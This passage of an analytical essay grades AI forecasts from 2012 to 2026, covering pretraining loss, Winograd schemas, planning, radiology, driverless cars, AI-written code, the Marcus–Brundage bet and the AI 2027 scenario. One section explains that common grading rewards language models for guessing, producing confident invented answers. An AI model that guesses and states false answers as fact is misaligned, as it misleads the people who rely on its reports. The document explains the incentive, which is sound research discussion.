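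OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about five months after Marcus suggested in his essay that deep learning was hitting a wall. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86 per cent right, against 70 per cent for GPT-3.5, so if there was a limit, it was not where Marcus had suggested.

What happened after GPT-4 is more complicated, and until November 2026 outsiders could only guess at it. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good answers, often follows it. The standard measure of pretraining is the *loss*, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, and average the negative logarithms:

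L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He takes almost the opposite view to Marcus, holding that the intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data and that most other methods only harness it.

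In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. These yearly falls raise the typical probability of the correct token by about 2 per cent and 17 per cent respectively.

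The slow stretch gives Marcus some support. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A 2023 forecast that OpenAI would get little more out of pretraining for the next two and a half years would have been right.

But the models kept improving by other means. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For scale, the best score on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks rose from 144.6 to 158.6 between March 2025 and March 2026. So Marcus was right that loss leaves out a lot of what matters. But he had expected comprehension to lag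 behind prediction, and in this comparison reasoning improved with little change in pretraining loss.

The fast stretch has at least two explanations. One is that research on pretraining has actually sped up. The other is that OpenAI was catching up. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the plateau came from one company's engineering problems, and the steep fall is partly catch-up. Neither explanation leaves much room for a limit inherent in the method. The measurements are also open to doubt, because OpenAI tested on a small set of its own code and changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. Mowshowitz thinks the curve's shape is unlikely to be an artefact.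 Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

What people mean by scaling also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small, but the results suggest that "just add more data" was never a good description of what developers were doing. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with public weights would still improve about half as fast as they do now if their pretraining loss stayed fixed.

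Marcus's 2022 title was wrong if read as a claim that deep learning was about to stall. The narrower claim that pretraining alone would bring diminishing returns for a while holds for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, but Marcus did not limit himself to it.

### What a successor's success shows

Marcus and Alexander's 2022 exchange centered on testing newer models with prompts that earlier ones had failed. One of Marcus's prompts described a thirsty person with a bad cold who had accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Later models correctly identify the mixture as harmless.

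This method exaggerates progress, even if nobody trains on the published prompts. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of such questions correctly, and its errors are more or less random. A critic tries 50 questions and publishes the 20 failures. A second model that is no better will get about 12 of those 20 right, so the score on the published list rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

Critics usually respond with a new list of failures, which has the opposite bias. The second model will fail about 20 of the next 50 questions, and a critic can publish those 20 as proof that nothing has changed. To measure progress fairly, someone has to write the questions before seeing any answers and give both models the full set. Success on old failures does refute anyone who said those particular failures were permanent.

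Marcus also offered to bet that if GPT-4 had the same basic architecture as GPT-3 with more data, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures. He explains in Astral Codex Ten that they really disagreed about whether improvement would stop short of human level.

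People did find such failures in GPT-4 soon after its release, so the forecast was right. It was also nearly certain to be right. If a model fails a fraction *e* of questions, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a language model has an error rate of 1 per cent, a critic who asks it 300 questions has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. We can therefore learn little about a model's reliability from the failures a critic finds unless we also know how many questions the critic tried.

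Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but the comparison illustrates that wrong answers to questions like these don't prove a whole faculty is missing, since nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a faculty that adults have.

He ended with probabilities, which makes his side of the exchange easier to score. He gave a 97 per cent chance that a language model Marcus would admit was significantly better would arrive before 2030. That has happened, for a Brier score of 0.0009, though it was a safe forecast. He gave a 66 per cent chance that a model would make "few or no embarrassing errors" in practical reasoning by the same date, and suggested comparing it with a ten-year-old. Current models would very probably beat the ten-year-old, but they still make embarrassing errors, so the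 forecast is open. He was "close to 50-50" on whether scaling alone could produce human-level reasoning.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a better kind of test because it predates the systems that passed it. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. They designed the test so that a system couldn't easily find the answers by applying statistical techniques to large bodies of text.

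At first the test worked as designed. In a 2016 competition on similar questions, the best program got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing. In 2019 GPT-2 got about 71 per cent on the standard set of 273 questions. Later that year a network with extra training on a larger set of similar questions got about 90 per cent, close to the human score.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two colleagues conceded that the challenge had been beaten. They still did not think the winning systems had common sense, since many of the questions were online and word associations gave some of them away. But the expectation that text statistics would not be enough to beat the challenge was a clear miss. The critics deserve credit for admitting this in print, which researchers on either side have rarely done.

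### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, made the most precise claim in this period about the limits of language models. In 2024 he and his colleagues argued that the models cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves, but can suggest plans for a separate program to check.

Kambhampati's group mainly used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a target. A program checks every plan. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. The group then disguised the puzzle by giving the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" and "feast", but kept the rules the same. Renaming the actions doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems. This was strong evidence that it was relying on familiar words.

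In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones, but 24 per cent of a set of longer problems. A year later Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a respected conventional planner, and found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard tasks. GPT-5 still solved fewer tasks when they were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

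Kambhampati's group calls o1 a "large reasoning model" and treats it as a different kind of system. The distinction has some merit, since reinforcement learning had changed how the model worked through a problem, and the group's experimental results on earlier models still hold. But o1 is still a network that writes its answer one token at a time, with no planner attached. Most people who heard "language models can't plan" in 2024 would have expected o1 to fail at planning. The claim therefore counts as a failed forecast, and it holds only for models that answer without first reasoning.

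### Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in the New York Times. They argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain, because explaining means saying what could not be the case as well as what is.

That claim has no threshold, so it can't be scored as it stands. Later work in mathematics counts against it, because a proof shows that something could not be otherwise. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and that 42 per cent of them came with a complete proof that a computer had checked.

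Chomsky and his co-writers make one concrete prediction in the essay, though they hedge it. They say a language model may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. The prediction was wrong, since current models give the correct reading and can explain the grammar behind it.

They also held that these programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small networks on English and on scrambled versions of it, some with rules that depend on counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison with more languages and found that in most cases the networks learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. Chomsky may be right about this, at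 least for small networks trained only on text.

### The list for 2029 and the bet with Brundage

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
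- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five. Other people added money until the stake reached $500,000, but he never replied.

Four of the five tasks, slightly reworded, reappeared in a bet that Marcus and Brundage signed on 30 December 2024. They left out cooking so that the bet would not depend on robots. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides. The tasks may not need ten separate systems, and each may take roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

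At these odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The bet is worth taking for Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below that. We can therefore infer that Brundage was very confident, but almost nothing about how confident Marcus was.

The judges have not ruled on anything. The statuses below are an assessment as of 5 December 2026.

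| Task | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Probably within reach | Models can process feature-length video; knowing when to laugh is untested |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably within reach | Models can read whole novels; in 2024 GPT-4o still judged many claims about new ones wrongly |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Close | Searching sources helps a lot, but invented details persist |
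| Master almost any new video game within hours | Not shown | Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, but it took hundreds of hours and special tools |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably within reach | A program can look up every citation, though lawyers who skip this step still get caught |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unclear | Length is no longer the obstacle, but "reliably bug-free" is a very high bar |
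| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Not shown | No book has critical support at that level |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | The same |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguable | Strong results in mathematics; the human share is in dispute |
| Convert proofs from the literature into checkable form | Probably within reach | AI already writes computer-checked proofs of hard new results |

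The evidence is best for the last task. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Anthropic's Claude, and the communities around the proof checker Lean and its library, Mathlib, verified the proof (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Many of OpenAI's results also have computer-checked proofs. But these are new proofs, and the bet is about converting published ones, which may leave out steps or contain errors.

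The bet originally covered every published proof, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the wording, it was narrowed. The system must now succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas that build only on mathematics already in the formal libraries or accessible with a limited amount of further reading. Nobody appears to have run exactly that test. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the paper's original one. Leech and colleagues noted that, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet done this for its results.

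The verdict on the discovery task depends much more on how the judges interpret it. Leech and colleagues thought that at least three of OpenAI's results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But OpenAI supplied its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to know how much people contributed to the rest. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained about the missing details and wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of proof checking "with no generality whatsoever". Those two options cover nearly every possible outcome. He was more definite about Alpöge's proof, writing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone.

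Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails at two of the ten tasks. If the judges decide that AI has written no Pulitzer-calibre books and no Oscar-calibre screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight of the others, including the video games and the bug-free code. On present evidence, Marcus is more likely than not to win, even though AI may already be able to do half the list. A win would only weakly support his wider views, because prize-worthy screenplays have little to do with whether networks can reason.

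### Invented facts and uneven reliability

Marcus's best forecasts are about reliability. In 2022 he cited research from Google showing that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He correctly predicted that 2024 would bring no robust solution to hallucinations, and there was still none through 2025 and 2026. He deserves full credit for this, since many people in the industry had treated hallucinations as an early problem that would pass.

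The cause may not be the one he had in mind, though. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of marking models rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is 10 per cent sure should still guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

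*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

OpenAI's own figures show that a language model can make far fewer errors by declining to answer more often. On a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. A neural network can therefore learn to decline questions without any symbolic machinery, but an error rate of 26 per cent means that the problem of false answers remains.

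Models have also improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Even in mathematics, where models are now strongest, OpenAI withdrew three of its 372 results and repaired 14 others within days, although repairs are normal in research.

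| Claim | Verdict | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque and colleagues (2012): text statistics will not easily solve Winograd schemas | Miss | The critics conceded |
| Marcus (2018): common sense is outside deep learning's scope | Miss | |
| Marcus (2018): learning by prediction won't advance inference, interpretability or debugging | Partial | Wrong about inference |
| Marcus (2022): deep learning is hitting a wall | Miss | OpenAI's pretraining did slow from 2023 to 2025 |
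| Marcus (2022): failures in GPT-4 will be easy to find within a day | Hit | Alexander agreed in advance |
| Alexander (2022): a much better language model before 2030, 97 per cent | Hit | A safe forecast |
| Alexander (2022): few or no embarrassing errors before 2030, 66 per cent | Open | |
| Marcus (2022): AI will not do the five tasks in 2029 | Open | Films, novels and proofs look likeliest to fall |
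| Chomsky and colleagues (2023): models may well misread "too stubborn to talk to" | Miss | Hedged |
| Chomsky and colleagues (2023): models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones | Open | Experiments conflict |
| Kambhampati and colleagues (2024): language models cannot plan by themselves | Miss | Survives for models that answer without reasoning |
| Marcus (2024): no robust solution to hallucinations that year | Hit | Still none in December 2026 |
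| Brundage (2024): eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Implied confidence of at least 91 per cent |

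## Forecasts by neural-network researchers that proved too high or too low

The critics' worst forecasts were that language models would never do things they soon did. Connectionists have made similar mistakes, but their best-known error since AlexNet was to expect too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now".

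### Radiologists

Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Digital Health Frontier Column*. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed ten years at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

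Gans separates the prediction from the advice. The prediction specifies a class of system, a date and a threshold, but not whether the task is reading scans or doing the whole job.

Five years was too short even for reading scans. In 2017 Andrew Ng announced that a network from his Stanford group could diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists. In 2021 he explained that hospitals made little use of such networks because a model that matched radiologists on Stanford's images got much worse at an older hospital down the street with an older machine. A human radiologist would do fine there.

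Networks did become useful for particular tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women, whose first results came out in 2023, radiologists working with AI found at least as many cancers with 44 per cent less scan reading. But a radiologist has to recognise a wide range of conditions. In a 2025 test on 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent and GPT-5 30 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51 per cent a few months later.

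Hinton's advice was much further off than his prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, that there is still a shortage, and that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 per cent between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. Training takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have stopped getting new radiologists in about 2021, while caseloads were climbing.

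This happened even though radiologists use a lot of AI. By 2025 US regulators had cleared around a thousand AI devices for the specialty. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and cheaper imaging has increased demand for scans.

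Suppose reading takes half of a radiologist's time on each case, and AI halves that reading time. Each case then takes 75 per cent as long as before. If the number of cases grows by a quarter, the hospital still needs 94 per cent of its radiologists.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (summarised in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). This is a reasonable defence of his prediction, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if image analysis is nearly all of a radiologist's job.

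### Driverless cars and the one-second rule

Company leaders gave many dates for the arrival of driverless cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016 Mark Fields, then head of Ford, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

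Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to selected residents of Phoenix in 2017, with a safety driver in the car. It opened a driverless service there to the general public in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Argo AI, which was building Ford's system, closed in 2022. Tesla began its robotaxi service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Brin's forecast was therefore right if rides with a safety driver count and about three years too early if they don't, while Fields's and Musk's forecasts were wrong.

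The capability itself came late, because rare situations matter so much in driving. A car that fails only once every 1,000 miles, when it meets something it can't handle, will do very well in a demonstration, but a million such cars, each driving 30 miles a day, would fail 30,000 times a day. Once Waymo's cars could manage without a driver in one suburb, the company still needed years of mapping, testing and applying for permits to reach other cities. These forecasts are also a poor test of connectionism, because mostly executives made them and the early cars relied heavily on detailed maps and hand-written rules.

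Ng's rule of 2016 has the same weakness. He wrote that AI could probably automate, either now or "in the near future", any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The rule can't be scored because it doesn't specify an error rate or a date. The error rate matters because some tasks, such as driving, involve many judgements of that length, including whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. A network may be able to make each one with 99 per cent accuracy, which would be excellent for sorting photographs but useless for driving.

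The rule also doesn't cover the biggest surprise since 2022, how well networks do on tasks that take a person hours. This doesn't refute Ng, who wrote "if" rather than "only if". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, lists a more cautious view of his, that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is still decades away or longer.

### LeCun's two arguments against language models

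Yann LeCun made the opposite mistake, about a kind of network he was not trying to build. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if the table is pushed. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and said that a machine trained purely on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

This is an unusually clear claim about a limit, and it was proved wrong within the year. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on text alone, could answer the question. The text did not need to state the fact directly, because ordinary stories contain many sentences that make sense only if things resting on a moving surface move with it.

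Later models could have learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's example, but they also solve new ones. In 2023 he posed a harder puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can turn. Current models solve this as well. LeCun can fairly point out that describing a table is different from moving one, but his claim was about learning the fact.

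His more general argument, from 2023, was that errors must accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. Let ε be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − ε)^*n*

If each token has an independent 0.001 chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

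The formula needs ε to be the same at every token and the errors to be independent. It also assumes that no later token can repair an earlier mistake, and this assumption does most of the work. Suppose instead that an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r* at each token. The chance of being on track after *n* tokens is then

P = r/(r + ε) + ε/(r + ε) · (1 − r − ε)^*n*

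If *r* is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If *r* is 0.01 and ε is still 0.001, P levels off at 91 per cent as the answer gets longer.

Reasoning models showed that networks can learn to correct themselves. On a 2024 American school mathematics contest, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1, which writes far more before it answers, solved 74 per cent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run in which a model's score on the same contest rose from 16 to 71 per cent while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model had learned to go back and recheck its steps. Both o1 and DeepSeek's model still wrote one token at a time, so LeCun's formula implied that their longer answers would be worse.

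The argument has some merit, since long tasks remain harder than short ones. But a model's design does not fix its error rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours. If the chance of a fatal error per minute of work is constant within a task, it must have fallen about 180-fold between those models.

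LeCun first put a date on his view in January 2025, when he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use the present kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. That forecast can be scored in January 2030.

### Forecasts about scale

In a 2015 review of deep learning in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton said they expected neural networks to have a large impact on language understanding over the next few years. This forecast gave only a rough date, but it was right. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and language models led most language benchmarks by 2019.

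They also expected learning without human labels to become far more important, and networks to handle text better once they learned to attend to one part of it at a time. Both happened, though transformers replaced the recurrent networks that they expected to use attention. Their forecast for vision was less accurate. They expected much of the progress to come from networks that learn where to look through reinforcement learning, but most of it came from networks that take in the whole image. They gave no dates for these other expectations and didn't specify how much progress would count as "much".

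Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the most quoted connectionist forecast, although it is mainly about the past. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge, and that this would continue. Events since then fit the essay well, but its forecast has no date. Sutton doesn't think language models vindicate it. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that they won't represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. He also counted search, which symbolic programs had always used, as one of his two general methods.

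The scaling laws of 2020 are the clearest connectionist success. Kaplan and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models and found that, given enough data, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant. Ten times as many weights therefore multiply the loss by about 0.84. The largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion weights. A few months later GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many, came out close to the curve that relates loss to computation. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI used a similar curve to predict its final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the prediction was accurate. These forecasts named a system and a quantity, and they could easily have been wrong.

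"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) wrongly advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow as fast as model size. Their 70-billion-weight model beat an older 280-billion-weight model trained with the same amount of computation. The 2020 paper's scaling laws also forecast only pretraining loss, which was about the same for GPT-4o and o3 although o3 was much more capable.

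Dario Amodei, a co-author of the scaling laws who now heads Anthropic, said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars, help with coding and hold conversations within five years. Models did all three by 2024. But he was recalling these broader forecasts after they had come true, so they deserve less credit than the published curves.

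### Ninety per cent of the code

At the same event, on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

If he meant everybody's, he was plainly wrong. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), they estimated that AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. Later studies looked for explicit traces of AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found them in 6.7 per cent of the commits (saved changes) in its sample of projects in March 2026, up from 1.6 per cent in December. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)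 found them in 17 per cent of proposed changes to open-source AI research code by the middle of 2026. Both of these counts are minimums, because a programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot usually leaves no trace.

The more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50 per cent of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. Amodei had meanwhile called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer pressed him, he said it held for many teams but not uniformly.

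Informal claims from Anthropic have continued to exceed its published figures. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's published figure for May 2026 is more than 80 per cent of merged code. So 14 months after the forecast, the published figure still didn't establish 90 per cent even at Anthropic.

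But he was right that a very large change was coming. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, a month before he spoke. A forecast of 20 per cent by May 2026 would have been much less accurate than his.

The share of code is also a poor measure of what AI contributes. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and has AI add 900 lines of throwaway scripts, the AI's share is 90 per cent, although it has replaced none of the programmer's work. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast, says that AI may well have been writing 90 per cent of all new lines by then, but that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written.

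Amodei made a more important forecast that evening when he said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and able to do any remote work, would exist in two to four years. Treating this as a 75 per cent probability by March 2029 gives him a Brier score of 0.06 if such models exist by then and 0.56 if they don't.

### The pace of "AI 2027"

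*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are forecasters more than neural-network researchers, but they build on the connectionist expectation that scaling and training will keep working. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

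In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the measurable items ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for *m* months after publication would happen after *m*/0.65 months, so events that the scenario places at the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027.

| Item | Predicted | Actual |
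|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding test score was already 72 per cent when they wrote, so it rose by only about a fifth of the expected amount. The overall figure depends on how the 15 items are combined. Averaging them individually gives the higher figure, 75 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To their credit, the authors preferred the lower figure.

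Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark items, which were among the scenario's weakest, so dropping them may explain part of the rise.

Then they found that their forecasts had been too slow. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate by METR to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by then at less than 4 per cent. If the estimate is right, the log score for that forecast is at least 3.2, as bad as the score for a confident "cannot". However, METR's range for the total speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

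| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brin (2012): the public can experience driverless cars within five years | Partial | In 2017 there was still a safety driver |
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015): large impact on language within a few years | Hit | Loosely dated |
| Hinton (2016): deep learning better than radiologists within five years | Miss | Good at some tasks, not the full range |
| Fields (2016): Ford car without a steering wheel in service by 2021 | Miss | Capability |
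| Ng (2016): tasks of under a second | Unscorable | No error rate or date |
| Sutton (2019): general methods that use computation will keep winning | Open | Undated "will" |
| Musk (2019): a million robotaxis in 2020 | Miss | Capability |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020): loss falls predictably with scale | Partial | Right about the curve, wrong about how to divide computation |
| LeCun (2022): text alone cannot teach that objects move with a table | Miss | GPT-3.5 answered correctly |
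| LeCun (2023): errors must accumulate without a major redesign | Miss | Models learned to correct themselves |
| LeCun (2025): present language models no longer central within five years | Open | Due January 2030 |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90 per cent of code in three to six months | Miss | About half at Anthropic after seven months |
| Amodei (2025): perhaps essentially all code in twelve months | Unscorable | "May" |
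| Amodei (2025): Nobel-level models in two to four years, 70–80 per cent | Open | Due by March 2029 |
| *AI 2027* (2025): pace of progress in 2025 | Partial | About 65 per cent of the predicted pace |

### The direction of the errors, and who stood to gain

Both camps tended to overrate the method they were working on and to underrate the ones they had rejected. Symbolic researchers underestimated networks, and some, including Simon, Minsky and Lenat, expected too much of their own programs. Connectionists since Rosenblatt have expected too much of networks too soon, though LeCun underestimated language models because he considered their design a dead end. The advances that Hinton and the car makers predicted have been arriving late and only in part, whereas critics who said "cannot" ruled them out altogether.

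Famous forecasts make forecasters as a whole look more optimistic than they are. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it had collected for 2025 were too high, and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looks at broader groups and finds that forecasts over the previous 18 months were typically too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

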